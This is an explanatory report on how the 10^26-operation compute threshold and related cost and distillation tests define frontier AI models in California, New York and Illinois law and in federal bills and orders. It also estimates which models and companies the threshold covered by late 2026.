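If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the largest student went through them three times, it trained on 12 billion tokens. This fine-tuning would have taken 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^10), or about 5 × 10^21 operations, which is one twenty-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. At the speed and price assumed earlier for H100 chips, it would cost about $7,000.

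Later that month OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had itself used the outputs of OpenAI's models for distillation. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If OpenAI was right, a company could get close to the frontier with about a thirtieth of the US compute threshold, partly by training on the outputs of models that others had paid to develop.

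State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act two months later, on March 27. The bill doesn't mention DeepSeek or explain the $5 million figure, so the figure's closeness to the reported cost of V3 may be a coincidence.

### What the distillation clause would have caught

At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have lowered the effective compute threshold for distilled models to about one twenty-eighth of 10^26. A student model with 30 billion active parameters would have reached that lower threshold after training on about 20 trillion tokens. The compute that the teacher model used to produce its answers would not have counted, because the cost covered only the student's own training run.

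The distillation clause would have worked best on the large AI companies' own products. They often train a very large model and then distill it into a smaller, cheaper one that far more people use. The June text, unlike SB 53, would have required a large developer to have a safety protocol for the small model too, and would have barred its release if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

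DeepSeek itself would probably have escaped the law's requirements, which applied only to large developers. A company that distilled someone else's frontier model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but fallen $94 million short of the spending threshold for a large developer. It would have needed to make seventeen such models to cross that threshold. The six small models based on R1 would not have counted as frontier models, because R1 was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and the small models cost far less than $5 million to train.

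The wording left other gaps:

- **The teacher's size.** The teacher had to meet the first definition, with its 10^26 operations and $100 million. Distilling a model that was itself distilled didn't count. As chips became cheaper, more teachers would have fallen below $100 million, and their students would have dropped out with them.
- **The student's size.** The student had to be smaller than the teacher. A company could have used a rival's answers to train a model of the same size.
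- **The method.** The clause covered only "supervised" techniques, in which the student learns to reproduce given answers. If the larger model instead scored the student's own attempts, as in some reinforcement learning, the clause would arguably not have applied.

The definition of distillation could also have covered too much. Text written by AI models is now common online, so a developer may train on a larger model's output without intending to. The definition did not require intent, although it did require the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A company that buys answers from a rival's model usually can't find out how much compute went into that model, so it might not have known whether it was making a frontier model.

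Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique of the signed text, called the clause a "knowledge distillation trap". It also objected that New York had no practical way to enforce the law against a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, and asked whether the law would burden only American companies. The enforcement problem is real, but it affects any state law about foreign software, and the amendment did not solve it. It is a weak reason for dropping the distillation clause in particular, since that clause most clearly affected large American companies.

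### From the signature to the amendment

New York's governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature changes it the following year through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the lower house, then negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text and kept several of New York's own provisions.

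Hochul's reason, given in the memorandum that accompanied her signature, was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This was a fair criticism of some parts. The bill prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" without defining how much risk that was, and the distillation clause was hard to apply. The criticism was much less true of the 10^26 figure, which stayed in the law.

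The sponsors had argued for the original bill by pointing to the dangers of AI. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a press release from June 2025, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. Gounardes also introduced the Senate version of the amendment, S 8828. Its findings, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead emphasize transparency and say that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are needed to inform the government and the public. They don't mention distillation or the cost of compute. The amendment most likely dropped both rules because California's law had neither.

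Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York technology companies, welcomed that alignment on the day of the signing as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. The federal government was also putting pressure on states. Eight days before the signing, Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes.

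S 8828 repeals and replaces the law's original article. The new definitions, including the rule for counting later training, match California's almost word for word. The unit also changed slightly, from "computational operations" in the June text, which gave integer and floating-point operations as examples, to the exact phrase used in the 2023 order.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the amendment was introduced on January 6 and passed the second chamber on March 11. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, March 19, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. On a literal reading, the cost and distillation rules seem to have been in force for about a week before the amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

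### One company under both versions

A hypothetical company has $50 million in yearly revenue and no affiliates. It spends $150 million, at market prices, on a single run that takes a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations, and it releases the model in New York. The company would have been a large developer with every duty in the law under the text Hochul signed in December, but under the amended text it would be a frontier developer and not a large one.

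| Subject | Signed text (December 2025) | Amended text (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | write, follow and publish a safety protocol, send it to two state offices, review it yearly | no duty |
| Test records | keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | no duty |
| Release | use appropriate safeguards; no release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | publish a short report with basic facts about the model |
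| Incidents | report safety incidents within 72 hours | report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| False statements | prohibited, if made knowingly, in the documents the law requires | prohibited about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | none specified |

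The definition of an incident has changed a great deal, although the incident rules look similar in the table. Under the signed text, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may not hear about it until somebody has been hurt.

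The last row may matter most to the company. Section 1427 of the amended law lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from a large frontier developer. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, likewise concludes that the act's most onerous requirements and their civil enforcement apply only to large frontier developers. Under the signed text, a first penalty could have equaled a fifth of this company's yearly revenue.

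If the same company had $600 million in revenue, it would have the extra duties that California places on large frontier developers, and it would also have to register. The amended law would still not prohibit it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because the amendments removed that prohibition for developers of every size.

The amendment also covers companies that the cost condition would have excluded. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $93 million would have had no duties under the signed text, but now has all of them. The new test is stricter for an established company with a cheap model and more lenient for a startup with an expensive one. This spreads the cost of compliance sensibly, but the startup's model, which took more compute, may well be more dangerous.

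At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0, which would bring back a spending test. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on developing them over three years, to close a potential gap for well-funded firms that have not yet released public products. The test would use a company's total development spending, so nobody would have to estimate the cost of a single training run. The company in the example would still be far below the $1 billion threshold.

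Covered companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and independent examiners licensed by the state would evaluate their safety practices. The state could also limit the computing power companies use for training if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the most important provisions because regulators now depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

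### What the Department of Financial Services can change

The amended law creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. Tech:NYC (2026) supported the office's creation as a source of clear and consistent rules.

The department's rulemaking authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad, doesn't expressly include changing the definitions. Section 1429 lets the office adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Section 1420 of the statute sets the 10^26 operations and $500 million thresholds, and a regulation can't override a statute, so only the legislature can change them. From January 1, 2028, the office must produce a yearly report that includes any updates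 to the law it recommends, which could include changes to either number.

DIGIT can probably interpret vague terms in the statute that affect how the threshold works. New York copied California's counting rule, so in both states it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original training run. DIGIT could settle that question for New York by regulation, within the limits of the statute's wording, while California's Department of Technology can only advise its legislature.

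DIGIT can also add to the duties of companies that are already covered. Section 1429 doesn't limit the additional reporting to large frontier developers, so the office could perhaps require the $50 million company to describe its safety tests. It would have trouble enforcing this, because section 1427 provides no penalty for smaller developers.

### The register of large developers

New York's clearest addition to the California model is mandatory registration. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. In September 2026, Hochul announced that the state would start directing companies to register that November, according to *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), a local news report. The registration portal was open by November 10, when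 the governor's office announced it in a press release that the State University of New York republished as *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The release describes the portal as a place for "Large Frontier AI Companies to Register and Comply" with the act's safety, transparency and reporting requirements.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Registration is due by January 1, the day the law takes effect.

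The statement must give the company's names, its addresses in New York, three contacts and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, so many public companies will have nobody to list. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. They also pay for the office's work on the law, and the department sets how much of the total each company owes. Few companies exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so each company's portion could be substantial.

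Failing to register costs $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of a percent of the smallest large developer's revenue, although the attorney general could perhaps also seek the $1 million penalty for failing to submit a required document. (The clause setting the daily penalty refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the law doesn't define.)

The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders will be able to see for the first time which companies accept that they have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations and have enough revenue to count as large. The list won't name the models, and the statute doesn't require companies to state how much compute they used, though the office can ask for more information than the statute lists. The March 2025 draft would have required large developers to report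 the total compute cost of their frontier models to the attorney general every year, but lawmakers had removed that requirement by June.

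## Illinois, other states and Washington in 2026

Illinois became the third state to write 10^26 operations into law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's. It draws most of its text from the California and New York laws and adds a yearly outside audit. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0, according to *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a flyer from Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

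### The Illinois definitions

Most definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue and the rule for counting later training. The act therefore also leaves open whose training counts when one company modifies another's model.

Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California. California's definition depends on how much compute the person "has used, or intends to use", which probably protects a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model. Illinois drops those words and covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with computing power that meets the statute's technical specifications. Those specifications include the rule for adding up compute, so Illinois has a somewhat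 better argument than California that a company which adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a published 9 × 10^25 model is a frontier developer. The present tense also makes it unclear whether the Illinois definition covers a company that trained a frontier model in 2025 and has trained nothing since. On a literal reading, the company no longer "trains" one, but a court may not want to excuse it if it is still selling the model.

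Most of the duties resemble those in earlier state laws. The reports on new models follow California's law, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents follows New York's. As in New York, large frontier developers must also register, but they do so with the state's emergency management agency and renew every year instead of every two years.

Illinois made it harder to keep the threshold current than California did. Under SB 315, the state's emergency management agency must recommend any updates to the act in a yearly report, but the first report isn't due until January 1, 2029, two years after California's first review of its definitions. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required a state technology department to review the definitions, much as California does, but the Senate sent it back to committee in May.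 SB 315 also bars local governments from regulating frontier models, so Chicago, for example, can't set its own lower threshold.

### What the auditors check

*Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the act as the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Legislators had earlier included outside audits in SB 1047. They also added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage. New York's first draft also required audits, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

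The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

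The auditor mainly decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act's transparency section, including whether it has followed its own safety framework. The company writes that framework, so an undemanding one makes the audit easier to pass. An audit still improves on self-reporting, because the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departures from the requirements.

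An audit can't catch a company that wrongly believes, or pretends, that its largest model is below 10^26 operations, because such a company wouldn't hire an auditor. The attorney general would have to suspect independently that the company was over the threshold, and the act doesn't require companies just below it to disclose their compute. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue would initially risk 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

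### Massachusetts, Michigan and a bill with "or"

Massachusetts S. 2630 would use the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to CSIS. It would also follow California on audits by requiring developers only to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. As of June 2026, the bill was still at an early stage.

Michigan HB 4668, which was also far from approval in June, would not use the 10^26 figure. According to CSIS, the bill would apply only if the developer has spent more than $5 million on compute for the model and, over the previous 12 months, more than $100 million on compute for its models. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

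Michigan's test would therefore cover much smaller models than the California, New York and Illinois laws do, provided their developer spends heavily. The $5 million figure, which New York's distillation rule also used, corresponds to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at $2 per H100-hour. The small models that large AI companies distill from their biggest ones could easily qualify, whereas the three state laws cover such a model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. But Michigan's bill would not cover a company whose only large training run that year produced a 10^26-operation model for $93 million. CSIS thinks the test was meant for DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model depended on much more spending beforehand. It also mentions an Illinois bill, HB 3506, with a similar test, so Illinois legislators had an alternative to a compute threshold to consider.

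Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or cost more than $100 million in compute. At $2 per H100-hour, the cost criterion would cover models trained with more than about 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

The bill has a different purpose from SB 1047. It would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. A wider definition would therefore give that protection to more companies.

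### The order against state AI laws

The Trump administration wanted to eliminate these laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. CSIS reports that the order creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlines restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

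The order can't repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The threat of withholding money might work better, since a governor can weigh a lost grant against a law that affects only a few companies.

So far the order has not removed the 10^26 threshold from any of the three statutes. New York enacted its amended law three months after the order and opened its register in November 2026. Illinois knew the federal position when it passed SB 315. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

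The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and still argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published at the end of November.

### From the House draft to the FRONTIER Act

Congress can displace state laws, and on June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would do so. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

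The draft kept the 10^26 threshold and much of the states' system of frameworks, reports and incident disclosure. It also barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* concluded that this would affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. States could still regulate how people use AI, though the forum pointed out that a rule about how a company trains or tests a chatbot before release is hard to classify as regulating either development or use.

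Unlike the state laws, the draft counted a company as even an ordinary frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded startup with almost no sales could have trained a model of any size without federal duties, and the draft would have stopped the states from imposing their own.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the same broader framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) removes the revenue condition for ordinary frontier developers, so the startup would again have basic duties. The bill has two higher tiers, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

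- a large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development
- a very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending

The table applies the different tests to three hypothetical cases.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | Michigan HB 4668 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $50 million in yearly revenue and $300 million of AI spending over three years trains a model above 10^26 operations for $150 million | basic duties | covered | basic duties |
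| Retailer with $600 million in yearly revenue trains one model just above 10^26 operations for $93 million and does little other AI work | full duties | not covered | basic duties |
| AI company that spends billions each year makes a small model below 10^26 operations for $6 million | small model not covered | small model covered | small model not covered |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, and would have to consider raising it at least every two years. The bill requires the official to take better algorithms into account, although they are a reason to lower the threshold. If a later model matched today's frontier with less compute, the Under Secretary could do nothing about it, and the bill might also prevent states from acting.

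The threshold would also have more serious consequences than in the 2023 order, where it only triggered reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would normally extend to modified copies and to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs. But the Secretary could not issue an initial order against an equally dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because it would not be a frontier model. To limit the harm from false alarms about large models, the bill requires a written finding for a final order and lets the developer contest it in court.

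The new preemption clause covers a narrower subject than the June draft's. It applies to state obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although its phrase "new substantive obligations" might suggest that existing state laws survive. It mentions no three-year limit.

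The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

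Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress are keener on AI regulation, but that their bills would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

### A federal definition without a number

Two days before the House draft came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which defines frontier models completely differently. CSIS links the order to Anthropic's restricted April release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release, then settled for a voluntary arrangement.

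The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. The order contains no compute figure. Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or approval requirement.

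The 2023 order also defined its subject by capability but relied in practice on a count of operations, while the new order relies on measuring the capability directly. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations that is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities could therefore be a covered frontier model under the new order but not a frontier model under California law. A model above that threshold that is mediocre at hacking would be a frontier model only under California law.

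The federal definition suits its narrow purpose better than a compute threshold would. To fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them, the government needs to know which models can find them, and training compute is only a rough guide to that. But the definition covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at cyber operations.

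The states could not easily copy the definition because its test is classified. A company may be able to find out from the NSA whether its model qualifies, but it can't check for itself. That is tolerable when participation is voluntary, but a state that wanted to fine a company for missing a deadline would have to show that the company could have known it was covered. A classified test would also do badly on two of the criteria for California's annual review, which are whether companies can tell early on that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

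### Why legislatures copied the figure

The evidence that Illinois copied its definitions is very strong. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls California's law a model for the act, and the act's wording supports this. Illinois even copied New York's undefined term "large frontier model" in the clause on penalties for failing to register. Du Buclet's separate Illinois bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, reused the California law's title and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute.

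Why legislators wanted to keep the number is less well documented. Wiener explained in 2024 that 10^26 operations was more than developers had used to train any model so far. That was no longer true by 2026, and Illinois did not give a new reason. Its act goes straight from the title to the definitions, without any findings about compute.

CSIS attributes the similarity of frontier AI rules to what it calls coevolution. The same companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in several processes at once, and key state legislators coordinated with each other, so in its view the European Union did not simply export its rules to the United States. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California Report and was a vice chair of a group that worked on the EU's code of practice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired another of the EU groups.

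This is a plausible account of why so many rules require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, but it explains the number less well. People working separately on the same problem may agree that compute is a useful measure, but they are unlikely to all choose exactly 10^26, and the EU chose 10^25. CSIS itself treats the 2023 order as the reference point for most of the state bills. The figure seems to have passed from the order to Wiener's bills in California, then to New York and Illinois, and from the states to the House bill. Shared advisers may have made the copying easier, but their presence doesn't show that any of them argued for keeping 10^26.

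Companies have publicly supported matching rules. Tech:NYC praised New York's alignment with California for reducing the patchwork of state laws, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed building a federal law from the state laws. Carahsoft's flyer lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of SB 315. This is good evidence that companies wanted the same definitions everywhere, but weaker evidence that they wanted the 10^26 threshold in particular, since any figure would reduce duplicated work if every state used it.

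The California, New York and Illinois laws also let a developer meet some state duties by complying with federal standards that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard also violates state law. California and New York allow this route only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. The law firm thinks these clauses may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly overrides the state laws.

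None of the clauses requires the federal standard to use 10^26 operations. But matching definitions would make substitution simpler, and legislators may have kept the number partly for that reason. They may also have kept it because negotiating a new number would have reopened an argument California had already settled. Both explanations are inferences from the texts.

Illinois's clause would be most useful if Congress passed federal rules without expressly displacing the state laws. Even then, a company would need a federal audit to substitute for the Illinois one. The retailer in the table would still have to hire an auditor for Illinois, because it has enough revenue for Illinois to require an audit but spends too little on AI for the FRONTIER Act to require one.

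## Which models and companies the threshold reaches at the end of 2026

In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's database: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The real number above the threshold is almost certainly higher, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute and the count leaves out models without an estimate.

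### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch records the figure. Otherwise Epoch works it out from the model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If the developer has disclosed none of this, Epoch may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database in a copy retrieved on November 26, 2026, explains how Epoch counts operations. Epoch includes both pre-training and fine-tuning, treats a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, and does not adjust for numerical precision. The state laws also include training after pre-training and ignore precision, so Epoch is trying to measure roughly what the laws define.

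Epoch labels each compute estimate with a 90 percent confidence interval: "confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of exactly 10^26 operations therefore has an interval of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

Epoch AI has also tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for the largest Llama 3 model was about a third too low. Epoch didn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra computation when they answer, so their scores may not reflect their training compute in the same way.

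Epoch's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, while CSIS puts it above. An average-sized error in Epoch's estimate would be enough to move it across the threshold. The list also gave a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is not among CSIS's three models. Only xAI's two models are clearly above the threshold in Epoch's published estimates. Eight of the 33 models on the 2025 list had no figure, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

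### The leading models and the Chinese open-weight models

A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most estimates for newer models are informal and based on the chips the companies had available.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nesov assumes 1.3 trillion active parameters, and the post's other assumptions imply about 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 156 trillion in total. The standard formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens) then gives about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. These inputs are guesses about a secret design, but the model would still be above the threshold if the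 estimate were ten times too high.

Another forum estimate, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, had 10 to 25 times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. With Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, that is 2.1 × 10^26 to 5.3 × 10^26.

| Model | Estimated operations | Estimate by | Above 10^26? |
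|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | yes |
| Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 | Nesov | very probably |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 | 2.1 to 5.3 × 10^26 | *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* | probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | unclear |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25, or about 1.8 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, Nesov | unclear |
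| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Epoch AI | no |

The two figures for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, are on opposite sides of the threshold. If the higher one is right, GPT-4o crossed it before Grok 3, which people usually call the first model to do so.

For the newest models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best evidence is the general trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, that rate gives 2.6 × 10^27 operations by March 2026, so a leading model would have to use 26 times less compute than that to miss the threshold.

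The companies can easily afford such a run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $93 million to $139 million calculated earlier for a run of 10^26 operations is about 1 percent of that.

The best Chinese open-weight models are probably still below the threshold. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, released in early 2026, which comes to 6.8 × 10^24 operations. To reach 10^26, its successor GLM-5.3 would have needed almost another fourteen times that amount. Nesov thinks Chinese developers keep the number of active parameters low partly because they lack compute for pre-training.

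They do have some, however. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. That equals about 105,000 H100 chips, which could finish a 10^26 run in four weeks at the speed assumed earlier. So a Chinese model above the threshold is quite feasible, and one may already exist.

### The forecast of 30 models by 2027

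Epoch AI had expected more models above 10^26 operations by now. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its researchers projected each year's largest training run from spending on chips, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it had been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed 10^26. Two further scenarios varied the spending, the number of models released and how many of them came close to the largest in compute.

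| Scenario | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The three known models in May 2026 fall well short of even the conservative scenario. Part of the forecast may have been too high. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using much of their compute to experiment with training methods, which they want to get right before committing to a very large run. That would mean fewer large runs than the growth in total compute suggests.

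But the main input, growth in the largest runs, was about right. The median scenario assumed 4.6-fold growth a year, and Epoch now measures fivefold growth. Missing data probably explains most of the gap. Adding the likely cases from the table and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brings the total to around ten. Less prominent and unannounced models could plausibly put the true figure at the end of 2026 anywhere from ten to thirty.

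The legal count could be higher still, because Epoch treats versions built on the same pre-training run, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, as one model. The state laws require a developer to publish a new report when it substantially modifies a frontier model. Nesov believes that a single pre-training run produced GPT-4o, then o3 and later GPT-5.1. Epoch would count those as one model, but a company that releases three such versions above the threshold could have to publish three reports.

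### A covered company with uncovered models

A precise count of models matters less for determining which companies are covered, because one training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. Every leading US developer has probably done at least one. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but it relied on the three models with published estimates. Anthropic and Google are very probably covered too.

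All four of these companies meet the revenue test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each take in billions of dollars a year. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts under the affiliate rule, so xAI would meet the test even if its own sales were below $500 million.

The full duties still apply only to models above the threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in an October analysis of SB 53. Two similarly capable models can therefore face different duties if one took less compute to train. Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, but that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 operations, a law like SB 53, had it been in force in mid-2025, would have required xAI to report on Grok 4 but not OpenAI to report on GPT-5.

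By 2026 the companies' largest models are far above the threshold of 10^26 operations, so doubts about whether a model crosses it mainly concern their smaller models, including those they distill from the large ones.

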